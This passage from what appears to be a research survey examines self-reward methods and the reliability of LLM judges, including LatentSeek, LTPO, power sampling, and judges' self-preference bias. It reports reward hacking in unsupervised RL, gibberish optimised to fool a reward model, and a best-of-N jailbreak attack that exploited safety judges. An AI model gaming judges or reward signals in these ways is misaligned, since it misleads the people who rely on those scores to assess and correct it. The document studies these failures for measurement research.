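Two later papers include new runs of LatentSeek, and in both the gains are smaller or less general. *Amortized Latent Steering* (Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) tested LatentSeek on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Without the JSON requirement, it did no better than plain chain of thought, scoring 75.4% against 76.0% on MATH-500 with Qwen and 50.0% against 52.0% with Llama. With JSON, it scored 56.0% against 3.5% with Qwen and 48.7% against 5.0% with Llama. This again suggests that the largest gains come from fixing the output format.

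The study is small and its baselines are unreliable. Egbuna and colleagues ran some of the MATH-500 tests on only 224 problems. Their method adds a precomputed vector to the model's internal state, so with the strength of that addition set to zero, it should have matched plain chain of thought. Instead, it scored 91% on MATH-500, while chain of thought scored 76%. This 15-point gap is larger than most of the effects in question.

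Better evidence comes from a successor to LatentSeek whose authors include several of its original developers. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GradCuit*, describe a method that avoids broken text. It inserts a fixed sentence between the question and the answer, telling the model to work step by step, and edits the vectors for that sentence halfway through the model's layers. Every later token depends on those vectors. The update for vector z_i therefore uses the whole answer,

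R(x) · Σ ∇ log π(x_t | earlier tokens, z),

where the sum runs over all tokens x_t in the answer and the gradient is with respect to z_i. In LatentSeek, each vector's update uses only its own token. GradCuit also lets the model choose every token in order, with the earlier ones in view, so neighbouring words fit together.

Yu and colleagues compared the methods on five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the newest being Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 from 2025. They used GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model judged its own answers, giving 0 for correct or −1 for incorrect. It saw only the question and the final answer, so broken reasoning could not mislead it directly. The table gives average accuracy over the five models, in percent. Majority voting is self-consistency with five answers, and best-of-5 uses the judge.

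| Benchmark and prompt | Chain of thought | Majority voting | Best-of-5 | LatentSeek | GradCuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, boxed | 30.2 | 35.2 | 31.0 | 36.8 | 39.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, JSON | 31.1 | 36.8 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 37.2 |
| GSM8K, boxed | 85.4 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 88.8 |
| GSM8K, JSON | 80.3 | 82.9 | 78.9 | 81.0 | 84.8 |
| MATH-500, boxed | 66.1 | 66.9 | 67.4 | 69.2 | 72.0 |
| MATH-500, JSON | 54.0 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 56.1 | 65.0 |

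LatentSeek trails majority voting in four of the six rows and averages 60.8% across all six, compared with 62.1% for voting. Voting uses no judge, but it needs five full answers per question, which may be more than LatentSeek generated, so the comparison doesn't control for compute. Still, it shows that counting how often a model repeats an answer can work better than asking the model whether the answer is right. On Qwen3-4B with the boxed prompt, LatentSeek barely changed scores on GSM8K and MATH-500, where plain chain of thought already scored 88.1% and 87.2%.

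LatentSeek's largest gain with the boxed prompt was not replicated either. Li and colleagues had reported a rise from 50.2% to 78.5% for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. Egbuna and colleagues measured 54.0% without the search and 54.1% with it, and Yu and colleagues measured 81.7% and 82.6%. The plain model in Yu and colleagues' runs outscored LatentSeek in the original ones. Yu and colleagues allowed answers twice as long, which may explain part of this, but the original baseline looks too low. Li and colleagues' examples of failed answers include 197.5 both as the distance in the train problem and as the number of television episodes a boy watched on a Wednesday, which suggests a fault in the test runs.

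### Random directions with the same judge

Yu and colleagues also ran the control that the earlier noise test lacked. They replaced GradCuit's gradient with a new random direction in each round but still used the judge to decide when to stop. On three models with the boxed prompt, this variant averaged 60.6% over the three benchmarks, compared with 60.3% for reward-guided LatentSeek.

The near tie overstates how much the random nudges and retries contributed. GradCuit's added sentence alone raised these models from 55.9% to 57.8%, so the nudges and retries added 2.7 points, compared with about 4.5 for LatentSeek over plain chain of thought. The figures also come from single runs. When Yu and colleagues varied LatentSeek's learning rate on MATH-500 with Llama 3.2 3B, its accuracy ranged from 47.6% to 51.8%, and the recommended setting, which they used in the main comparison, gave the lowest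 figure. A difference of 0.3 points is too small to rank the two methods, but a random search seems able to achieve much of what LatentSeek does, provided that it can retry until the judge approves.

The gradient did help GradCuit itself. Over all five models with the boxed prompt, the full method averaged 66.6%, against 64.2% with random directions, and it did at least as well in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Yu and colleagues attribute this gain to reward guidance. However, an approval ends the search, so the score at every update is −1. Both versions therefore get the same information from the judge, that the last answer was unacceptable. The gradient's direction comes from the model's own probabilities for the rejected text, as in LatentSeek.

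The random and GradCuit steps also differed in size. Each random nudge had a total length of 0.001. GradCuit uses the Adam optimiser, which in the first round moves every number in every vector by about 0.001. For a dozen vectors of 3,000 numbers each, that gives a total length of 0.001 × √36,000, or about 0.19, nearly 200 times as far. Yu and colleagues did not match the step sizes, so some of the 2.4 points may come from larger steps rather than better directions.

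In these searches, the self-reward was useful mainly for deciding whether to stop or try again. The random variant gained 2.2 points over the inserted sentence alone, which was possible only because the judge rejected some wrong answers while leaving most correct ones in place. But the judge still approved too much, even when the text was fluent. With Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA-Diamond and the boxed prompt, GradCuit averaged 0.79 updates per question, so the judge had approved at least 92% of its final answers, but only 38.4% of all its final answers were correct.

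## How judges score text that is damaged or unfamiliar

The search that produced LatentSeek's garbled openings also changed the answers themselves, so those openings don't show how garbling alone affects a judge's scores. Researchers can test this more directly by deliberately damaging an answer and measuring how far its score falls. In most of these tests, models judge other models' answers, sometimes alongside their own, so the results concern model judges in general rather than self-reward.

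### Shuffled words and mismatched answers

ELOQUENT is a set of public competitions for testing language models. In one of the 2025 competitions, models scored, from 0 to 100, answers to questions about a text. They saw the text, the question and the answer, but were not given a correct answer to compare it with. The organisers then shuffled the words of the answers or swapped in an unrelated text, and expected scores close to zero (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025, *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*). The table gives the average scores.

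| Judge | Undamaged | Words shuffled or text swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 82.9 | 32.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.5 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 65.5 | 13.3 |

Mistral-7B's average score hardly changed when the answers were damaged. Its scores had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 48, about the largest possible with an average of 62.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. Nearly all of its scores must therefore have been close to 0 or 100, so it approved roughly 62% of the undamaged answers and 55% of the damaged ones. GPT-4.1-nano did best, perhaps partly because its prompt explained what each grade meant.

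Some of the remaining points may be deserved, or may come from how the organisers processed the scores. An answer such as "TRUE, SECTION C" is still readable when its words are reordered. The judges sometimes scored on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of out of 100, so the organisers multiplied every score of 1 or less by 100, which would have turned a genuine 1 out of 100 into full marks.

Fluent but mismatched answers scored even higher. When the organisers paired a question with the answer to a different one, or replaced or scrambled the question, Gemma's average score stayed between 59 and 67. Gemma once gave 95 to a clear account of how bacteria produce insulin, although the task required answers based on a text about a political party's election committee.

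### Stray sentences and planted faults

In *YESciEval*, D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch (2025) damaged whole paragraphs. Four open models (Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, and Mistral Large) used the abstracts of relevant papers to answer 421 scientific questions. The same models then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as correctness, cohesion and readability.

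Each criterion had a subtle and an extreme form of damage. For cohesion, the subtle form swapped the last two sentences and the extreme form shuffled all of them. Another pair of changes removed either one linking word or all of them. For correctness, the extreme form added sports news, so that an answer about nitrogen in the Pacific Ocean also reported the Olympic basketball final. D'Souza and colleagues describe the damage as breaking the syntax, but most individual sentences stayed grammatical.

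Llama 3.1 8B still gave these answers an average of more than 4 out of 5 for correctness. D'Souza and colleagues call this overscoring "optimism bias". They had decided that extremely damaged answers should score 1, which is severe for an accurate paragraph with a stray sentence. Even so, a judge that barely lowers its score when an oceanography answer includes a sentence about basketball is a weak check on quality.

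Judges from 2026 also miss many planted faults. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026) used language models to insert faults such as omissions, unsupported claims and reasoning errors into answers. On GSM8K, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 96–98% of the original answers correctly but changed their verdicts on only 41–68% of the damaged versions. The much smaller Gemma 3 4B judged about 90% of the originals correctly but changed its verdict on only about 10% of the damaged versions. Some faults may have left the solution correct, in which case the judge was right to keep its verdict. Even so, high accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how often a judge noticed that an answer had got worse.

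Changes that should make no difference can also affect the score. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On most benchmarks, the judges were least reliable when only the layout had changed, such as by adding spaces or blank lines. Each test had only 10 to 16 items, so a single item could shift a result by up to ten percentage points.

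### Safety judges on unfamiliar replies

Safety researchers use model judges to decide whether a reply to a harmful request is harmful. These judges usually agree well with people on standard test sets. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four of them on less familiar material. Four open models replied to 100 harmful requests under five methods of attack, and people labelled 6,642 of the replies.

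On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time, three of the judges were right between 51% and 59% of the time. Changing the threshold for calling a reply harmful would not have helped much. For replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge rated a random harmful reply as more harmful than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

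The way the researchers chose the replies probably explains much of this. To save labelling effort, they kept only replies that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 remaining replies harmful, so the first judge was wrong about 78% of them.

Replies to plain requests were among the hardest to judge, so the odd, high-perplexity text that the researchers expected attacks to produce can't be the main cause of the judges' errors. One judge was right about only 45% of the replies to plain requests when they came from Llama 3.1 8B, and 58% when they came from Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy depended on which model had written the text, even without an attack.

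### Too few bad examples in training

Judges may score damaged answers generously because their training includes few such answers marked as bad. D'Souza and colleagues tested whether adding these examples helps, using Llama 3.1 8B. Training on ordinary answers alone made the model even more generous to damaged ones. Further training on damaged answers alone made it too harsh on everything. With a mixture of both, it gave fairly high scores to undamaged answers, about 3 to subtly damaged ones and about 1 to extremely damaged ones.

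Training had rewarded those scores, and the test answers were damaged in the same ways as the training answers. The experiment therefore shows that a judge can learn to penalise particular faults, but not that it would penalise new ones.

Some evidence suggests that judges trained to reject empty replies also reject new examples of them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that some judges accept replies with no content, even when the judges have the correct answer for comparison. Adding 20,000 nearly empty replies, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 other training examples cut the false-positive rate to almost zero, including on empty replies not in the training data.

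Text can also be unfamiliar to a judge because a newer model wrote it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers by the same model. On competition mathematics, judges trained on answers from older models, such as Gemma 2, did worse on answers from newer ones, such as Gemma 3. Retraining on the newer answers helped. Judges trained on newer answers did worse on older ones, which also fits the idea that unfamiliar text is harder to judge. But they were about as accurate on the older answers as judges trained on those answers, so unfamiliarity reduced accuracy less in that direction.

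### Scoring the meaning behind the damage

A judge might also recover the intended meaning of a damaged answer and score that. Language models have been good at this for years. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled all the letters within each word and asked GPT-4 to restore the sentences. GPT-4's versions needed 95% fewer single-character edits to match the original than the scrambled text did. *Word Form Matters* (2025) cites later work that found several other models similarly robust.

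If judges score the meaning they can recover from a damaged text, their scores should stay level as the damage increases, then drop once the meaning is lost. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, found this pattern when they randomly replaced, deleted or inserted characters in 545 short answers by students. The scoring system, built on GPT-5-series models, graded answers about situations such as a conflict in a group project from 1 to 5.

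| Characters edited | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 1.17 |
| 10% | 3.21 | 1.13 |
| 20% | 3.08 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 2.98 | 1.18 |
| 35% | 2.80 | 1.24 |
| 40% | 2.24 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 1.70 | 1.01 |

At a 30% error rate, which can turn "spelling errors" into "speloiVg errgprs", the average score fell by only 0.13. The system heavily penalised fluent answers to the wrong question, so it was responding to content and not just scoring leniently. However, its developers designed it to ignore spelling, and it calculated the final score with a statistical model fitted to human grades. A judge that gives a grade directly may react differently.

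*What is Good?* (2026) provides small-scale evidence for the same conclusion. When researchers degraded literary passages, the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and QwQ each deducted about 0.4 points for damaged vocabulary and about 3 points for damaged structure. The comparison used only a handful of passages, and QwQ's results came from a single run.

Judges also do badly when asked about fluency directly, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they look past the surface of a text. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two judges with experts on 320 summaries, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement on coherence was 0.50 for Gemma 3 and 0.59 for Qwen 3.5, but on fluency it was −0.42 and −0.11. The grading instructions told the judges to look for formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower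 case, so the judges may have reacted too strongly to the surface of the text rather than looking past it.

Telling a judge to read literally may not stop it from filling gaps. In *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next applied published grading schemes that left some cases uncovered and put others in several categories at once. The model often picked a single category without mentioning the problem, and an instruction to apply the text exactly as written made no difference across 13 defects. The model was repairing grading schemes, not answers, but a judge that repaired answers in the same way could supply a missing step and then give credit for it.

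Recovery can't account for the high scores of mismatched answers in ELOQUENT. Their meaning was already clear, and it didn't fit the question.

### Scattered errors and a search that selects among them

Even if a judge gives damaged text low scores on average, its errors may vary more on that text than on ordinary text. A search for high scores would then have more greatly overrated candidates to select from.

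Suppose, purely as an illustration, that scores follow a normal distribution. Fluent candidates average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and damaged ones average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The expected best score among N candidates is

average + standard deviation × m(N),

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with average 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 2.51 for 100 draws and 3.24 for 1,000.

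| Candidates of each kind | Expected best, fluent | Expected best, damaged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The best damaged text outscores the best fluent text when m(N) exceeds (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.2 − 0.1) = 3, which happens at about 440 candidates. In a pool with equal numbers of both kinds, a score above 0.95 is about two and a half times as likely to belong to a damaged candidate. A search of ten candidates would carry little risk of returning damaged text, but a search of several thousand would tend to return it, even though the judge scores fluent text higher on average.

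It is less clear whether real errors are more scattered on damaged text. In the ELOQUENT test with shuffled words or swapped texts, the standard deviation of Gemma's scores rose from 27 to 40, but GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 37 to 27 and Mistral's barely changed. In Walsh and Ivan's test, the spread grew slightly up to 40% damage and then shrank. These figures also include real differences in quality between answers. A better test would score many damaged versions of the same answer.

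Judges tend to disagree more about damaged text. Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano put 82% of ordinary model answers in the same third of the scale, but only 56% of answers with shuffled words. Šindelář and Bojar suggest treating this disagreement as a warning sign. That only works if the judges make different mistakes, and the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often made the same ones. Three of them were right about only 17–30% of the replies that all the other judges got wrong, and averaging the judges' scores did not solve the problem.

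A search can exploit a mistake that all judges share when only some candidates trigger it. The same study included a best-of-N attack, with harmfulness as the score and N up to 10,000. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate according to the judge and the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

Optimisation can also find text that random sampling would almost never produce. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that a leading reward model gave an average score of −3.4 to random gibberish, 17.5 to answers from GPT-5, and at least 33.6 to gibberish optimised for a high score. The best of eight random sequences averaged only −2.3, so a lucky draw can't explain the high scores. A judge that gives random nonsense a low score may therefore still give optimised nonsense a high one. However, this was a separately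 trained reward model, so the result doesn't show that models judging their own outputs fail in the same way.

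## Searching for the text a model finds most probable

The simplest self-reward is the probability a model assigns to its own text. Optimised gibberish that can get high scores from a separately trained reward model would score badly here, because a language model assigns gibberish a very low probability. But machine translation researchers found in 2019 that the most probable text can also be useless.

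### Exact search in translation

A translation program usually uses beam search to look for the most probable translation. Beam search extends a fixed number of partial translations one token at a time and keeps the most probable ones. It can miss the most probable translation overall, so Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search that always finds it. A translation's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. Their program could therefore safely drop a partial translation once it became less probable than the most probable complete one found so far.

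They translated 2,169 English sentences into German. BLEU, the quality measure in the table, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation.

| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was an empty one. With a larger and better model, this was still true for 25.8%. Beam search worked well only because it often failed to find the most probable translation. *Neural Machine Translation*, a survey also from 2019, reports the same problem with ordinary searches, where BLEU peaked at ten candidates and the translations became too short beyond that.

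A product of probabilities favours short texts. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens, including the marker that ends it, and the model gives each a probability of 0.7. The product is 0.7^20, or about 0.0008. An empty translation consists of the end marker alone, so it is more probable if the model gives that marker a probability of 0.001 at the start. A ten-token translation with the same probability per token would have a probability of about 0.028, well above that of the empty one. This effect of length fits Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Long sentences also have many good translations, which divide the probability among them, but only one empty translation.

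The usual correction for length divides a translation's log-probability by its length. When Stahlberg and Byrne tried this on about half the sentences, the BLEU score of exact search rose from 27.2 to 36.4, and the translations were about the right length. Beam search without the correction still scored slightly higher, at 37.0.

Averaging can also reward repetition. Once a text has repeated a phrase several times, a model often gives the next repetition a very high probability. The 20-token text above has an average log-probability of −0.36, or a perplexity of 1.43. If the model then repeats its last phrase for 80 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the average rises to −0.08 and the perplexity falls to 1.08. The score improves even though the text is worse, and a filter that rejects high-perplexity text would not catch this failure.

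### Sharpening a model's own distribution

A less extreme method, called *sharpening*, makes probable answers more likely without always choosing the most probable one. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raised the probability of each complete answer to a power α and rescaled the results to add up to one, which widens the differences in probability. When α is 4, an answer that was 1.5 times as probable as another becomes about five times as probable.

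Lowering the temperature does something similar to each token separately, but the result can be very different. Suppose a model can write three answers. Answer A has a probability of 0.4, while B1 and B2 have 0.3 each and share the same first token. Sharpening whole answers with α at 4 gives A a probability of

0.4^4 / (0.4^4 + 0.3^4 + 0.3^4) = 0.61.

Low-temperature sampling first chooses between the opening tokens, which have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, so it produces A with a probability of only 0.4^4 / (0.4^4 + 0.6^4) = 0.16.

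Whether sharpening helps depends on which answer is right. If A is right, accuracy rises from 40% to 61%. If B1 and B2 are two ways of writing the right solution, accuracy falls from 60% to 39%. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines a "self-reward gap" δ, which shows whether correct answers have a higher log-probability than wrong ones. If δ is the difference between the two averages under the sharpened distribution and P is the accuracy, then

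dP/dα = P(1 − P) · δ.

So more sharpening raises accuracy as long as δ is positive, and lowers it when δ is negative.

A program can't list every possible answer to calculate the sharpened distribution. Karan and Du's program writes 192 tokens at a time and, after each block, makes ten attempts to revise the text so far. Each attempt picks a random position and rewrites everything after it. The program accepts the new version with probability

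min(1, [p(new)/p(old)]^α · q(old)/q(new)),

where p is the model's probability for the text and q is the probability that the rewriting step would produce it. The second ratio keeps the program from favouring versions just because the rewriting step produces them often. Since it sometimes accepts a less probable version, the program samples from the sharpened distribution instead of climbing to its peak. On MATH-500, this took almost nine times as many tokens as writing one answer.

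The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, in percent. The last column is for models trained on mathematics problems with known answers.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened answers | Trained with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

These gains show that a model's own probabilities help indicate which answers are correct. However, lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation, produced 62% to 77% of each gain. Sharpening whole answers also beat low temperature for all three models on a programming test and on graduate-level science questions. An α of 4 worked best, and Karan and Du note that maximising probability isn't necessarily the best way to improve reasoning.

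*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later found smaller benefits from the same method with Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama 3.2 3B. The method raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.4 to 3.5 points over sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already favours probable tokens more than ordinary sampling does. Given eight attempts at each problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once with the method and 408 without it. The method therefore made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve.

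On the harder AIME problems, the two Qwen models showed no consistent improvement. The share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Because the program mostly compares versions of equal length, stopping early can't raise the score much, but repetition can.

More accurate sharpening doesn't always help either. *Power-SMC* (2026) introduced a faster way to sample from approximately the same distribution. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) compared it with a more accurate method on Phi-3.5-mini, a relatively weak model. As in translation, getting closer to the target gave worse results, with the more accurate method scoring 43.6% on MATH-500 against 46.6% for Power-SMC. Sharpening also reduces variety, and *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns that this can undermine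 methods that combine several samples, since repeated samples may agree on the same wrong answer.

### Raising confidence without writing any text

*Thinking on the Fly* (Ye, Liang and Shan, 2025) describes Latent Thought Policy Optimization (LTPO), which adds up to ten placeholder tokens to the question and adjusts the vectors that represent them at the model's input. LTPO generates no text during the search, whereas LatentSeek needs a full written answer in each round.

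Each round of LTPO adds random noise to the vectors, runs the model once over the question and the noisy vectors, and scores how confident the model is about the next token at each placeholder. It then moves the vectors in the direction of the noise, by an amount that depends on the score. After at most 20 rounds, the model writes a single answer using the highest-scoring vectors. With Llama 3.1 8B, LTPO took about 32 seconds on average per AIME 2024 problem, compared with around 15 minutes for LatentSeek.

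The confidence score at one placeholder is

C = −(1/k) · Σ log P(v),

where the sum runs over the k most probable next tokens, and the reward is the average of C over all placeholders. The minus sign looks wrong at first, because a confident model gives its top token a log-probability close to zero. The high score comes from the other tokens, which become very improbable. With k at 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give

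−½ (log 0.99 + log 0.01) = 2.31,

while 0.5 and 0.5 give only 0.69.

This score measures confidence only if the top k tokens hold nearly all the probability. If the model spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens, each would have a probability of 0.00001 and the score would be 11.5. A search for a high score could therefore make the model either more certain or less certain. The score also doesn't directly measure anything about the answer, which the model hasn't yet written.

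The vectors themselves may hardly move during the search. Writing H for the vectors, ε for the noise, σ for its standard deviation, R for the reward and η for the learning rate, the update is

new H = old H + η · R · ε/σ².

For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, Ye and colleagues set η to 0.01 and σ to 10 at the start. With a reward of 5, the first update moves each number in the vectors by about 0.005, while the noise typically moves it by about 10. The noise shrinks in later rounds but stays much larger than the updates. In this setting, LTPO is probably close to best-of-20, where the candidates are random changes to the vectors and the score is confidence.

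The table compares LTPO with chain of thought, with placeholders left unadjusted, and with LatentSeek. The AIME rows give the number of problems solved out of 60, 30 each from 2024 and 2025. The other rows are percentages. For LatentSeek, each row uses the better of two prompts.

| Model and benchmark | Chain of thought | Unadjusted placeholders | LatentSeek | LTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 76.9 | 80.7 | 83.7 | 81.3 |
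| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 52.2 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 88.6 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 72.4 | 70.8 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME | 6 | 7 | 4 | 9 |

LatentSeek did at least as well as LTPO on GSM8K and MATH-500, so LTPO's advantage comes mainly from a few AIME problems. Ye and colleagues used one fixed random seed. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which compares a newer method with both LTPO and LatentSeek, averages its AIME 2024 results over eight runs because accuracy varies more on small tests.

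LTPO's gains also depend on tuning. Ye and colleagues chose separate settings for each model and benchmark. When they used the same settings on every benchmark for Llama 3.1 8B, LTPO scored slightly lower than the unadjusted placeholders on GSM8K, MATH-500 and another set of school mathematics problems, but solved two more of the 60 AIME problems. Adding the placeholders and their accompanying prompt, without adjusting them, may therefore explain much of the gain over chain of thought on the easier tests.

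Qwen3-14B, the largest model tested, solved 6 of the 60 AIME problems with ordinary chain of thought when answers were limited to 4,096 tokens. Raising the limit to 64,000 tokens increased this to 45, and adding LTPO increased it to 48. Allowing longer answers helped far more than optimising the model's confidence beforehand.

An appendix to *Thinking on the Fly* gives an example of the score rewarding a confident error. One MATH-500 problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that contains only the digits 0 and 2. The search led to the answer 120, with a reward of 6.375, while vectors that led to the correct answer, 2220, scored 4.781. The wrong solution was fluent and laid out in steps, but its answer contains a 1. Ye and colleagues prove that a small step towards higher confidence also raises expected correctness only if the angle between the gradients of the two is less than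 90 degrees. Checking this condition requires the correct answer.

### Training a model to be more confident

Training on confidence makes the sharpening permanent. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies *intrinsic rewards*, which come from a model's own probabilities or from agreement among its samples. One such reward is majority voting, in which the model answers a question several times and every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1.

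Suppose that training maximises this reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. The best solution multiplies the probability of every rewarded answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales. If the majority answer starts with probability p, its new probability is

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β at 1, a majority answer's share rises from 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83, 0.93, 0.97 and 0.99 over five rounds. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. Real training steps move the share only part of the way to the value the formula gives, but when He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on four individual problems, the majority answer's share rose from 7–15% to more than 98% within 50 steps.

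Training with majority voting at first matched or beat training with the correct answers on about 17,000 competition problems. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, a clear case of reward hacking. He et al. varied the temperature, batch size, number of samples and penalty for moving away from the original model, but nearly all settings eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable ones collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps.

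The collapses took the same two forms as in the translation examples. Answers became too short when the reward was the product of token probabilities, and filled up with repeated text when it was the average log-probability or low average entropy (entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens). Performance declined more slowly with majority voting, probably because that method compares final answers, so padding a solution with predictable tokens doesn't directly raise the reward.

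When He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, its greedy answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only three cases. In the other 22, training mostly increased the model's confidence in its initial answer.

Runs with 32 or 128 training problems did not collapse within 600 steps, but runs with 512 or more did. In one run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which almost all the majority answers were wrong. The model became more certain of those wrong answers, yet its accuracy on other competition problems rose slightly. The researchers suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally. That would explain why the damage doesn't spread, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy elsewhere improves.

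How long a model lasts before collapsing depends on how well its confidence tracks correctness at the start. Under majority voting, OLMo-2 7B collapsed after 34 steps and Qwen3-8B-Base after 383. Among the seven models tested, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, those that lasted longer generally gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. He et al. therefore propose a short self-reward training run as a low-compute way to choose which model to train, based on how many steps each takes to collapse.

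## Whether judges favour their own writing

A model usually gives its own text a higher probability than it gives other models' text. If its written verdicts also favour its own text, the reward it gives itself is too high even before any search for high-scoring outputs begins. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above those of other models or people. It is justified when the judge's answer really is better, and unjustified when that answer is wrong or no better than the others. The term doesn't imply that the model has a sense of self.

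Telling the two apart requires some measure of what the answer deserved. Researchers have chosen different measures, and this explains much of their disagreement.

### Self-recognition in news summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, suggested that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 2,000 news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail collections. Each judge was given an article with two summaries, one of them its own, and was asked to choose the one it preferred. In a separate prompt, it was asked to choose the one it had written. The table gives the average probability each judge assigned to its own summary, where 0.5 means no preference or no recognition.

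| Judge | XSUM, recognition | XSUM, preference | CNN, recognition | CNN, preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was partly justified. Human raters chose them over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time. GPT-4 chose its own summaries more often than that, but it also compared them with human-written ones, against which all three judges favoured themselves most.

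Panickssery's team tested whether recognising its own writing makes a model prefer it. They trained GPT-3.5 to pick out its own summaries, using 500 XSUM articles. On other XSUM articles, its recognition score rose from 0.54 to 0.90 and its preference score from 0.58 to 0.90. As a control, they trained models on unrelated questions, such as which summary was longer. Recognition and preference were still correlated, and the researchers concluded that side effects of the training didn't explain the link.

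The control results also fit a simpler explanation, that training taught the model to give the same answer to both questions. After training on the length of CNN summaries, GPT-3.5 chose its own summary 17% of the time when asked which one it had written, and 19% of the time when asked which one it preferred. It had probably learned to name the longer summary in both cases. A model trained to name its own summary might likewise keep naming it when asked which is better, even if recognising its own writing did not make it prefer that writing.

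Swapping the author labels gives more direct evidence. When XSUM summaries were labelled correctly, GPT-4 preferred its own with a probability of 0.73. This fell to 0.32 when the labels were swapped, so GPT-4 tended to favour whichever summary carried its name. On CNN summaries the swap made little difference, lowering the probability from 0.94 to 0.89, and it didn't affect Llama 2 on either collection.

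In most self-reward methods, the judge sees one unlabelled candidate at a time, which makes its own writing harder to recognise. When GPT-4 was shown single summaries and asked whether it had written them, it gave only a 4% chance for its own summaries and a 20% chance for Llama 2's.

### The perplexity explanation

Judges could also favour their own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour any text that has low perplexity for them, whoever wrote it. A judge's own text has low perplexity for that judge, so this preference would benefit it most.

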